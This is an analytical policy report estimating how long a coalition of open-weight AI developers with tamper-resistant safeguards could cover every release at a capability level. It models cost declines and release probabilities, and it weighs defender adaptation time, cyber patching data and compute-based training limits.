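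Amazon had the means to train a comparable model long before it released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that training Nova Pro in 2024 took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the comparable model in the running example. Amazon offered Nova Pro only through an API. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, Amazon presented Ergo as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models.

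Other developers have published models that fall short of this level. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-backed laboratory in Abu Dhabi, published Falcon-180B in 2023. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about as much as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, and it scored 112. With current methods, the same compute would have produced a comparable model. Organizations like this are easy to overlook in a list of today's strongest releases, but they have shown that they have the budget and are willing to publish.

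Eleven organizations had a model at 145 or above in the September data. About half of them had published weights at that level: five, or six if Thinking Machines counts. The other five were OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta. Between 30 and 80 organizations could probably have afforded to train such a model, and between 6% and 20% of those had published one.

The first ratio includes only developers that chose to build a strong general model, and the second includes many that may never try. Either can work in a forecast if it is applied to a count of the same kind of developer. Applying the one-half share to all 80 organizations that could afford a model would predict 40 publishers, several times more than are on record.

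Both shares are likely to change, because companies change their minds about releasing open models. Someone choosing coalition members in early 2025 would have put Meta near the top and might well have left out OpenAI, which had published no open-weight language model for more than five years. By August, OpenAI had published a model above 140, while Meta still had not published one.

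## Calculating how long a coalition could cover every release

Coverage at a given level of capability ends when a developer outside the coalition first releases a comparable open-weight model without the safeguard. It can't be restored at that level, because nobody can recall published weights. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, note that after people have modified the files and passed them on, neither the developer nor a regulator can see where they went. A developer that joins the coalition a week after publishing an unsafeguarded model therefore adds nothing to coverage at that level, though it helps at the next one.

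The calculation uses the date a developer releases a model's weights. Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026 and released the weights on July 27. Using the announcement date would introduce an error of eleven days, which is small in a coverage period of a year but not in one of two months.

The calculation depends on whether any willing developer outside the coalition can already afford to train a comparable model. If none can, the estimator works out when the richest of them will be able to. If several can, the estimator has to judge how soon one of them will decide to publish.

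### When no willing outsider can afford it yet

Let C be today's cost of a comparable model, B the budget of the best-funded outside developer willing to publish, and d the factor by which the cost falls each year. After T years the cost is C / dᵀ. Coverage ends when that equals B, so

T = ln(C / B) / ln(d),

where ln is the natural logarithm. As before, d is the catch-up rate times the 1.49-fold yearly gain in chip price-performance. For an outsider with a tenth of the money needed, coverage lasts as long as a tenfold fall in cost takes: 2.1 years at a catch-up rate of 2×, 0.85 years at 10× and half a year at 50×.

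Because the formula uses a logarithm, an error in B has a limited effect on the result. If the richest willing outsider has twice the estimated budget, coverage is three months shorter at a catch-up rate of 10× and about seven and a half months shorter at 2×.

For a more realistic example, suppose Moonshot had released Kimi K3 with a working safeguard, and the only willing outsider was a company like Arcee AI. By the earlier estimates, Kimi K3 took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and Arcee's Trinity Large took 1.3 × 10²⁴, roughly an eighteenth as much. With the same money and skill, Arcee could match Kimi K3 after about 13 months at a catch-up rate of 10×, 2.7 years at 2×, or eight months at 50×.

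The formula assumes the outsider's budget stays constant. If the budget grows by a factor of g each year, d becomes d × g. If an outsider starts with a tenth of the money and doubles its budget every year, coverage shortens from 2.1 to 1.3 years at 2×, and from ten to eight months at 10×.

It also assumes that the whole cost falls at the same rate. If V is the part that falls and S the part that doesn't, such as salaries, then

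T = ln(V / (B − S)) / ln(d).

For the $23.4 million model in the running example, V was $15.4 million and S was $8 million. At a catch-up rate of 10×, an outsider with $10 million would have to wait nine months, whereas the simple formula gives less than four. An outsider with less than $8 million would have to wait until people and data got cheaper. Either outsider would then still have to train the model, which might add three months.

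### When several outsiders could already publish

About 20 organizations could probably have afforded to train the model in the running example on the day its developer released it. The remaining uncertainty was how soon one of them would choose to release a comparable model.

Suppose that n outside developers can train a comparable model today and that their number grows exponentially at a rate k, reaching n × eᵏᵗ after t years. If the number triples every year, k is ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose also that each of them publishes at a yearly rate q, so that its chance of publishing in any short stretch of time is q times the length of that stretch. At time t the whole group publishes at a rate of q × n × eᵏᵗ. Adding this up from the start to time T gives the number of releases to expect, and the chance of seeing none is

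P(coverage lasts to T) = exp(−qn(eᵏᵀ − 1) / k).

The median is the time at which this chance has fallen to one half:

median = ln(1 + k ln 2 / (qn)) / k.

If five developers are outside the coalition, their number triples yearly, and each has a 10% chance per year of releasing a comparable open model (q = 0.1), the median time until the first such release is about ten months. If each developer's chance is only 2% (q = 0.02), the median is about two years.

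| Chance that coverage lasts at least | q = 0.1 | q = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 72% | 94% |
| 1 year | 40% | 83% |
| 2 years | 3% | 48% |
| 3 years | under 0.1% | 9% |

Cutting outsiders' willingness to publish to a fifth therefore makes median coverage only 2.3 times as long. If the number of outsiders stayed at five, the same cut would make it five times as long, increasing it from 1.4 to 6.9 years. The effect is smaller when the number of outsiders grows because most of the extra time falls in years when many more developers might publish.

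Reducing the number of outsiders has the same diminishing return. Cutting it from ten to five at q = 0.1 lengthens the median from six months to ten. The median depends on q and n only through their product, and each further halving of that product adds at most one doubling time of the outside group, which is about seven and a half months if the group triples every year. A coalition would have to halve the product repeatedly to add several years.

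### How willing the outsiders are

q is much harder to estimate than n. The best evidence comes from developers that have a comparable model and keep it closed. According to Epoch AI's May 2026 data, OpenAI had a model scoring above 145 from April 2025, Google from June, xAI from July, Anthropic from September and Meta from April 2026. None of the five had published the weights of a model at that level by September 1, 2026, which adds up to about five developer-years without a release.

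If q were 0.6 for such companies, the chance of seeing no release in five developer-years would be 5%, so a rate that high is unlikely. But the chance is 61% if q is 0.1 and 90% if it is 0.02. We can hardly distinguish between those two values from the record, although the median is ten months if q is 0.1 and two years if it is 0.02.

These companies are also weak evidence of how newcomers will behave. If the number of outsiders triples in a year, two-thirds of those at the end of the year could not have trained the model at the start. Some will be startups like Arcee or public projects like Marin, whose whole purpose is to publish. If the five original outsiders each publish at a rate of 0.1 and every newcomer publishes at 0.5, the median falls from ten months to six. If the original five publish at only 0.02, the median falls from two years to seven months. The two-year result therefore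 depends on newcomers being as unwilling to publish as companies that make their money from closed models.

Falling training costs hurt a coalition most by adding developers that it couldn't have recruited at the start because they weren't yet developing models. These newcomers are probably more eager to publish their models than the developers already outside the coalition.

### The most optimistic developer decides

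Even careful, well-meaning outsiders would be likely to end coverage if there were enough of them. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, study situations in which any member of a group can act alone in a way that affects everyone. If each member relies on their own judgment, the group acts whenever its most optimistic member approves, even if the rest think the action harmful. They call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value.

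In their model the step has a true value V, which is negative if it does more harm than good. Each of N agents sees V plus a random error of their own, and acts if the result looks positive. If p is the chance that one agent makes this mistake, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

When V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, p is 16%. The chance that somebody acts is then about 50% with four agents, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. None of the agents is selfish or reckless, and they are too pessimistic as often as they are too optimistic.

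Publishing an unsafeguarded model fits this description fairly well. People can reasonably disagree about whether to do it, since defenders and researchers also use open weights, and one developer can release such a model even if all the others refuse. A survey showing that the average developer opposes such a release would therefore be of little use in predicting how long coverage will last.

The curse also affects whom a coalition should recruit. Take ten developers, five with a q of 0.02 and five with a q of 0.18, and let their number triple every year with the same mix. With all ten outside, the median is about six months. The cautious five are presumably easier to sign up, but if they join and the others don't, the median rises by only two weeks. If the eager five join instead, it rises to two years. The coalition has halved the number of outsiders in both cases. (The calculation assumes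 that newcomers then resemble whichever group stayed outside.)

Bostrom and colleagues suggest ways for agents to escape the unilateralist's curse. They could vote, defer to an existing institution, or act only when they estimate the value of acting to be higher than they would require alone. In one version of the model, where good and bad actions are equally common, the best threshold rises from zero for a single agent to 0.54 for two and 1 for four. The essay *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that agents who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem. That may be right, but it helps a coalition cover every release only if all developers outside the coalition reason this way, including future ones.

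Companies also have commercial motives to publish weights, which the model leaves out. Krywko (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after unveiling Kimi K3 because demand had overwhelmed its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies run Kimi K3 on their own machines. A developer short of chips may therefore publish despite some doubts about safety, which makes q higher than honest disagreement alone would.

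A coverage estimate needs only the probability that somebody will act, so it doesn't depend on whether it is good that they do. Some people reject the word "curse" because they see unilateral action as mostly good. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends such action on its historical record, and Bostrom and colleagues concede that much recognized progress began with mavericks whom most of their contemporaries would have opposed. One of their examples is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most people with access to them presumably thought it wrong.

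### Decisions that move together

Both the probabilistic formula and the curse assume that developers decide independently, but one government or one prominent release can change many developers' decisions at once.

All five developers that had published weights at an ECI of 145 by September 2026 are Chinese. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that Beijing could certainly stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, and infers that officials did not regard DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. Webster thinks a growing cyber threat to China's own interests could change their minds. Cheung and Wang describe a proposed three-tier system in which developers would publish basic models freely, submit frontier models to a security assessment and in principle keep the most sensitive ones closed. In August, scholars and official media were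 still only discussing the proposal, but the Ministry of Commerce had already met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

A rule that applies to every developer may not restrain any of them. On October 16, 2026, China published a list of restricted exports that included 23 AI technologies (Chan, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*, 2026). According to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), the list restricts the export of models with more than two trillion parameters. But it exempts models that are already open, and developers who open one in future will receive a license automatically. Kimi K3 exceeds that limit with 2.8 trillion parameters, but a successor could still have open weights. The rule leaves q roughly unchanged, though officials could later lower q for every Chinese developer at once by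 ending the automatic licenses.

National rules also apply only within a country's borders. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to their own country's law, the unilateralist's curse reappears between countries, because the country that judges an action most favorably is the most likely to allow it. Even a strict Chinese ban on open releases would leave American, French and Emirati developers free to publish their models.

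Companies influence each other's release decisions even without a rule. In 2024, Zhipu did not publish the weights of its flagship model. Cheung and Wang quote a Zhipu director who says the company's leaders concluded from DeepSeek's R1 that a company could become famous by publishing weights and still earn money from its paid service.

DeepSeek's release decisions now formally depend on what other developers release. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of December 3, 2026, under which DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model available at the time and with leading closed models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), DeepSeek judges cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control separately instead of using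 an overall benchmark ranking.

| How the new model compares in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before it publishes the weights |
|---|---|
| Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| As strong or stronger, but below leading closed models | An analysis against "red lines", mitigation measures, tests without server-side filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
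| At or above the level of leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a documented safety margin |

Each new model is compared with those already online, so one release loosens the conditions for the next. A DeepSeek model that needs committee approval now could later be released under standard procedures if Moonshot publishes a stronger one. If other developers don't publish stronger models, the stricter conditions stay in force.

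A coalition could trigger this effect itself by publishing a very capable model with a tamper-resistant safeguard. If DeepSeek treated that model as the strongest one available, it could then publish a slightly weaker model without such a safeguard under the easiest of its own release conditions. This would depend on whether DeepSeek measured the coalition's model with the safeguard intact, because a model without knowledge of dangerous biology would not raise the level of biology capability that DeepSeek compares its own models against.

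Correlation between outsiders raises the chance of long coverage more than it raises the median. Suppose there are five outsiders, their number triples yearly, and a common influence is equally likely to set q at 0.02 or 0.18 for all of them. The average q is still 0.1, but compared with a fixed q of 0.1, the chance that coverage lasts a year rises from 40% to 51%, and the chance that it lasts two years rises from 3% to 24%. The median rises only from ten months to about twelve. Nearly all of the two-year chance comes from the case in which every outsider is restrained (q = 0.02).

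The same arithmetic applies when an estimator doesn't know whether q is 0.02 or 0.18. Calculating the chance for each value and averaging the two is better than putting the average q into the formula.

### Three starting points

A coalition formed today would have zero coverage time at any capability level that open models have already reached. That includes every level of general capability up to Kimi K3's, because its weights have been online since July 2026.

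Open-weight models have lately reached each level of capability about four to seven months after closed ones, so a coalition has a few months to form and prepare once a capability appears in a closed model. The share of releases it covers depends mainly on which of the leading open-weight developers are members.

Those developers published in quick succession. At an ECI of 140, the second to fifth followed the first by an average of two and a half months, and at 145 by about three. These delays imply a q of 4 or more, but they cover only developers that did publish. A q of 2 for the next level allows for some of them deciding not to publish. The table also includes five other outside developers with a q of 0.1, whose number triples yearly, to represent the five companies that have kept their comparable models closed. For a mixed group, the estimator multiplies together each part's chance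 of publishing nothing, then finds the time at which the product is one half.

| Starting point | Leading open-weight developers outside | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Level already open | Any number | None |
| New level, three of the five leaders join | 2 | Under 2 months |
| New level, four of the five join | 1 | 3 months |
| New level, all five join | 0 | 10 months |
| New level, all five join and the others have a q of 0.02 | 0 | 2 years |

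A coalition of all the leading developers could cover every release for ten months, but only for about three if one of them is missing. The last developer to join is therefore worth far more to the coalition than the first, and is probably aware of this.

Past releases suggest a similar duration for a coalition that includes every leading releaser. If the first five developers to release models at 140 had all used a working safeguard, coverage would have begun with DeepSeek's R1 update in May 2025 and ended between eight and nine months later, when MiniMax released a model at that level in February 2026. At 145, a coalition of the first five would have covered every release for about eight months if Thinking Machines published its July 2026 models, and for at least ten months otherwise.

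Those coalitions were chosen with hindsight, however. OpenAI would have been an unlikely choice in early 2025, and without it, coverage at 140 would have lasted just over two months, even if all the other early arrivals had been members. This figure counts gpt-oss-120b as unsafeguarded.

A broad coalition also has more members who might break their word. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that some parties to an AI agreement may see an advantage in violating it, and that distributed training and better algorithms make secret violations harder to detect. A model on a download site is visible to everyone, but by then the coalition no longer covers every release. If ten members each had a 2% yearly rate of publishing without the safeguard, whether deliberately or by mistake, the two-year median in the last row would fall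 to about a year and a half.

### Which input matters most

The table varies one input at a time from a base case with five outsiders, a q of 0.1, a median of ten months and a number of able developers that triples every year. The catch-up rate affects coverage here by changing how fast the number of able developers grows, which we calculate with the exponent of 0.5 from the earlier estimate. At catch-up rates of 2×, 10× and 50×, the number of able developers grows 1.7-, 3.9- and 8.6-fold a year.

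| Input | Range | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly release rate, q | 0.02 to 0.6 | 24 to 2.5 months |
| Outside developers at the start, n | 3 to 10 | 14 to 6 months |
| Catch-up rate | 2× to 50× | 12 to 8 months |

The release rate matters most by a wide margin. The catch-up rate matters surprisingly little, given that it changed the answer from 2.1 years to half a year when no willing outsider could afford the model. Once five developers can already publish, one of them is likely to do so before cheaper training has added many more. The catch-up rate matters more if outsiders are very reluctant to publish, because coverage then lasts long enough for newcomers to arrive. With a q of 0.02, the median is 2.9 years at 2× and 1.3 years at 50×.

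These figures assume that the level of capability stays fixed, that the coalition's safeguards hold, and that no thief posts a closed model's weights online. If any of these assumptions fails, misusers get the capability sooner than the formulas predict. The calculations also count every outside release as unsafeguarded, which is too pessimistic if some outsiders add good protections.

Assuming smooth growth could make the estimate too long or too short. The number of outside developers able to release a comparable model may stay flat for a while and then jump when a new method spreads, as reasoning training did in 2025. A coalition that started just before such a jump would have much less time than the median estimate.

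## Judging what limited coverage is worth and what could extend it

By the earlier estimates, a coalition of all the leading open-weight developers could cover every release at a new level of capability for about ten months, or for about three if one of them stayed out. Some people think even a few months are valuable because defenders can use the time. Others think only limits on training can keep a dangerous capability from spreading.

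### Time to prepare

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of delay an "adaptation buffer", the period in which people know what misusers will soon be able to do with AI but most misusers can't do it yet. Toner doesn't expect anyone to keep a fixed capability from spreading for good, because its cost falls every year and the rules would have to cover ever smaller developers. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

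The buffer starts before the coverage period, when a closed model first has the capability, or sooner if someone predicts it. Open-weight models have lately followed closed ones after four to seven months. If the first open-weight models with the capability have working safeguards, the coverage period extends the buffer beyond that lag.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes what people could do with the time. It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and who has them. Suppose a terrorist group uses AI to attack a power grid. "Avoidance" makes the attempt harder or riskier, for example through international agreements to track down and prosecute attackers. "Defence" makes the attack more likely to fail, for example by using AI to find and patch flaws in the grid's software. "Remedy"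 limits the damage afterwards, through backup power for hospitals and drills for restarting the grid. Remedies keep their value after coverage ends, because a backup generator works just as well when the attacker has a stronger model.

Adapting also requires a cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. This cycle can be slow, and Bernardi and colleagues point out that measures against smoking came decades after its harm was widely understood. Several of their nine recommendations, such as incident reporting and staged release (in which a company gives a new model to a limited group first), would start the cycle earlier.

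Leading developers can help because of the performance effect. Heim and Pilz suggest using the leaders' stronger models to find software flaws before anyone can exploit them with weaker ones. Leaders can also run many more copies at once. These advantages probably help much less in biology.

### What five months achieved

Anthropic tried this in 2026. On April 7 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders through Project Glasswing. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic, describe this as a head start in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. The head start ended about five months later, when Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, which Fasano and colleagues consider similarly strong at building attacks.

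Five months was enough for a large, well-staffed project. After roughly two months of work by more than 100 developers, Firefox shipped fixes for 271 flaws that Mythos had found, according to *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026). But pancake maintains another program, radare2, alone as a hobby, and received 372 reports in a single email in October.

Few fixes are on record across all projects. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* that by early November, Glasswing had found 37,966 possible flaws, and Anthropic's public register contained 5,276 that were real and distinct. Developers had fixed 217 of those, about 4%. The register must be missing some fixes, because Firefox's 271 alone exceed that number. Still, finding flaws clearly wasn't what delayed defenders. By October, Anthropic had manually reviewed only about 6,000 of more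 than 29,000 candidates. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used data-transfer tool, examined 34 of the reports he received and concluded that 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

A fix protects users only once they install it. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports a median time to patch of 87 days for flaws that attackers are known to exploit and 107 days for others. The data are from February 2026, before Mythos, so both figures may have changed.

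To compare these times with the calculated coverage periods, suppose developers need two months to write a fix, as at Firefox, and the share of unpatched systems then halves every 107 days. Suppose also that open-weight models reach the capability five and a half months after closed ones.

| Coalition | Median coverage | From closed model to first unsafeguarded open model | Systems still unpatched by then |
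|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.5 months | 50% |
| Four of the five leading open-weight developers | 3 months | 8.5 months | 28% |
| All five | 10 months | 15.5 months | 7% |
| All five, and outsiders very reluctant to publish | 2 years | 29.5 months | under 1% |

On these assumptions, the first three months of coverage are worth the most. They protect more than a fifth of all systems, while extending coverage from ten months to two years protects only another 6 or 7%.

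The estimates in the lower rows are too optimistic, because patching slows over time. If it continued at a steady rate, about 56% of the flaws open at any moment would be more than 90 days old. *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (Zorz, 2026) reports 86% to 97% for serious flaws at 1,293 firms. Many of the systems still exposed after a year presumably belong to organizations that hardly patch at all, and extra staff or a legal duty to patch would help them more than extra time.

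Defenders don't have to fix every flaw, though. Tsarfaty and Begam (2026) found in *What exploited vulnerabilities have in common* that real attacks concentrate on a small, high-impact subset. A firm that chooses well can therefore remove much of its risk early. Patching in a hurry also has drawbacks. Hendrix and Faler (2026) report in *Bugmageddon?* that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch what Mythos had found. They also mention a string of outages in November, at Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase among others, which suggest that hurried patches are breaking things.

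Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was. They often exploit it soon afterwards, as Pogorelec reports in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). In *Just a rumour of a bug is enough*, Madhavapeddy (2026) describes attackers probing a web server for a flaw minutes after he proposed the fix in public. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) report in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 built attacks from published Firefox fixes for only about $1,000 each. Releasing a fix during the coverage period is therefore safer than releasing it afterwards, because fewer attackers have a model that can work backwards from the fix to the flaw.

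Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubts that the delay mattered much. In October he wrote that releasing Mythos with open weights in April would have sped up a rise in security incidents but not caused a sudden jump, since little had visibly happened in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. A wave of critical flaws followed within weeks. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but says he is nervous about it. The lack of visible incidents in that month is weak evidence either way, because defenders had had five months to prepare by then.

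Preparing for biological threats takes longer than preparing for software threats. Toner's examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling protective equipment and developing a universal flu vaccine. A government could perhaps fill a stockpile in ten months, but researchers have been working on such a vaccine for decades.

### What partial coverage is worth

Even after the first unsafeguarded release, the safeguards on other models may still stop casual misusers who don't look for an alternative.

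The evidence for this is thin, since there seem to be no public data on which open models people choose for misuse. A few cases suggest that convenience matters even to skilled attackers. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points to two hacking campaigns that Anthropic has documented, one of them espionage. In both, the attackers used Anthropic's closed model, although the company could watch them and cut them off. But they may have accepted that risk only because open models were weaker at the time.

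Partial coverage also depends on the coalition having the more convenient model. In June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) described GLM-5.2 as rivaling leading closed models at agentic work for roughly half the running cost. If the cheapest strong model lacks a safeguard, even casual misusers will end up using it.

A more basic weakness is that a few misusers may do most of the harm. Suppose 100 people want to misuse a model: 90 casual misusers who would each do one unit of harm, and ten capable ones who would each do 100 units. If the safeguard on the most popular model makes half of the casual misusers give up, the number of misusers falls by 45%. But the capable ones find a model without the safeguard, so total harm falls only from 1,090 units to 1,045, or about 4%.

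The numbers are invented, but they illustrate which kinds of misuse partial coverage can reduce. It probably helps against fraud or abusive images, where the harm comes from many people who each do a little. It helps much less against a biological weapon, where one determined group could cause the harm. The benefit is likely to fade. Saxe describes a criminal economy with its own brokers and marketplaces, so one skilled seller could package an unsafeguarded model for customers who would never have set it up themselves.

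### Limits on training

Peter Barnett of MIRI holds that nobody can contain a dangerous model once it exists. *The Closing Window* classes a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it becomes so only after someone modifies it. By that standard, a safeguard that enough fine-tuning can remove doesn't make a release acceptable. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary hard drive. No state could prove to another that it had deleted every copy.

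Barnett therefore wants governments to keep the ability to stop anyone from training such models. States would ban training runs above a compute threshold and move all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers. Equipment there would check that nobody used the chips for a banned run, and inspectors would track new chips from the factory. States would also restrict research that makes general models more capable or helps people train across scattered sites, and they would verify each other's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

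Falling compute needs weaken these limits just as they reduce coverage. Suppose a dangerous model takes 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which may be what Kimi K3 took, and inspectors ignore clusters of up to 16 H100s. At 40% utilization, such a cluster does about 2 × 10²³ FLOP in a year, or 1/120 of what the model needs. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, it will drop to the amount the cluster can do in a year after 2.1 years. If it falls 2× a year, that will take 6.9 years.

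This is why the plan restricts research as well as chips. Barnett rates continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, and suggests that officials regularly interview researchers about their work. He concedes that interviews would be far less effective once AI systems can do the research themselves. Inspectors could respond to falling compute needs by monitoring smaller clusters, but their searches would become more intrusive. If a single consumer chip were ever enough, he thinks control through compute would probably no longer be feasible.

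Physical inspections of data centers could begin immediately, but Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research. One of the more practical ideas is to limit how much data can flow in and out of a group of chips, so that they can answer users' requests but can't take part in a large training run. A coalition that began to lose coverage after ten months couldn't count on such a system being ready.

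Critics object to what such controls would require. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares them with nuclear nonproliferation, which took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium. Barnett could answer that advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for now, since very few factories make them. He also cites the START treaties as a case of rivals accepting invasive inspections. Unlike training requirements, though, the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hasn't fallen tenfold in a year. A column in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls keeping dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to strengthen the security of their systems instead.

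Limits strict enough to prevent dangerous open releases would also prevent useful ones. Open-weight models give users a base that no provider can change or withdraw, and UK AISI relies on them for some of its own safety research. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that they help defenders too, as when Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach, but it also quotes a critic's reply that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

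Toner and Barnett disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner supports modest delays to open releases and sees a use for chip controls aimed at the frontier. She also says that adaptation is a much less promising answer to the danger of humans losing control of AI, whereas Barnett's plan covers both that danger and misuse. Barnett calls for steps, such as tracking chips, that would make a halt possible, but not for a halt today. For misuse at a fixed level of capability, Toner's approach seems more realistic, because training limits would also buy a few years at most unless states restricted research.

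### What could make coverage longer

The earlier formulas give a rough idea of what each measure would add. The base case again starts with five outside developers, each with a 10% yearly chance of publishing (q = 0.1). The number of developers triples every year, and median coverage is ten months.

| Measure | Input it changes | Assumed change | Median coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less publication of methods | Catch-up rate | 10× to 5× a year | 11 months |
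| Scarcer chips | Number of able outsiders | Compute costs twice as much | 12 months |
| Safeguards by default | Share of outside releases without one | Falls to a half | 15 months |
| Safeguards by default | Share of outside releases without one | Falls to a fifth | 2 years |
| Fewer willing releasers | Yearly release rate, q | 0.1 to 0.02 | 2 years |

Chip prices have little effect because compute is only part of a model's cost. Doubling the price of compute raises the full cost of a comparable model by about two-thirds, which cuts the number of outsiders able to afford one from five to about four, if that number varies with budget as estimated earlier. Even this overstates the effect, since higher chip prices don't affect a company that has already trained its model. Chip scarcity matters more when no willing outsider can afford the model yet. Doubling the price then delays the first outsider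 as much as halving its budget would, by three months at a catch-up rate of 10×.

Secrecy about methods follows a similar pattern, adding about a month in the base case. If the only willing outsider has a tenth of the money needed, cutting the catch-up rate from 10× to 5× extends coverage from 10 months to 14. But even if chip controls and secrecy together kept new outsiders from ever appearing, median coverage would rise only to 17 months, because the original five could still publish.

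Making outsiders less willing to publish has a much larger effect, provided it also works on newcomers. Outsiders may delay publication rather than refuse it permanently. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). A two-week pause extends coverage by at most two weeks, and by less if another outsider publishes in the meantime.

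Safeguards that outsiders adopt by default look like the best way to extend coverage, because they also reach developers eager to publish. In the earlier example with eager newcomers, making the five original outsiders more reluctant raised median coverage only from six months to seven. If four-fifths of all outside releases, including the newcomers', had a working safeguard, median coverage would rise to about 14 months.

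For that to happen, small developers would have to be able to adopt the safeguard with almost no money or effort. Many newcomers train on public collections of text, so a coalition could publish a good collection with dangerous biology removed, and anyone who used it would get the protection without extra work. Cyberattacks are harder to guard against this way, because the skills overlap with ordinary programming and some developers teach them on purpose. Z.ai, for example, trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities. Adoption would also be incomplete. Bernardi and colleagues mention that Mistral has released some models without safeguards so that users can choose their own moderation. All of this assumes a safeguard that survives determined fine-tuning, which nobody has yet demonstrated on a comparable model.

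Better forecasting gives defenders more time without lengthening coverage. Toner recommends both forecasting and delay, and gives the example of trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. If such trials showed that a capability was coming three months before any closed model had it, defenders would gain three months, more than they would get from doubling the price of compute.
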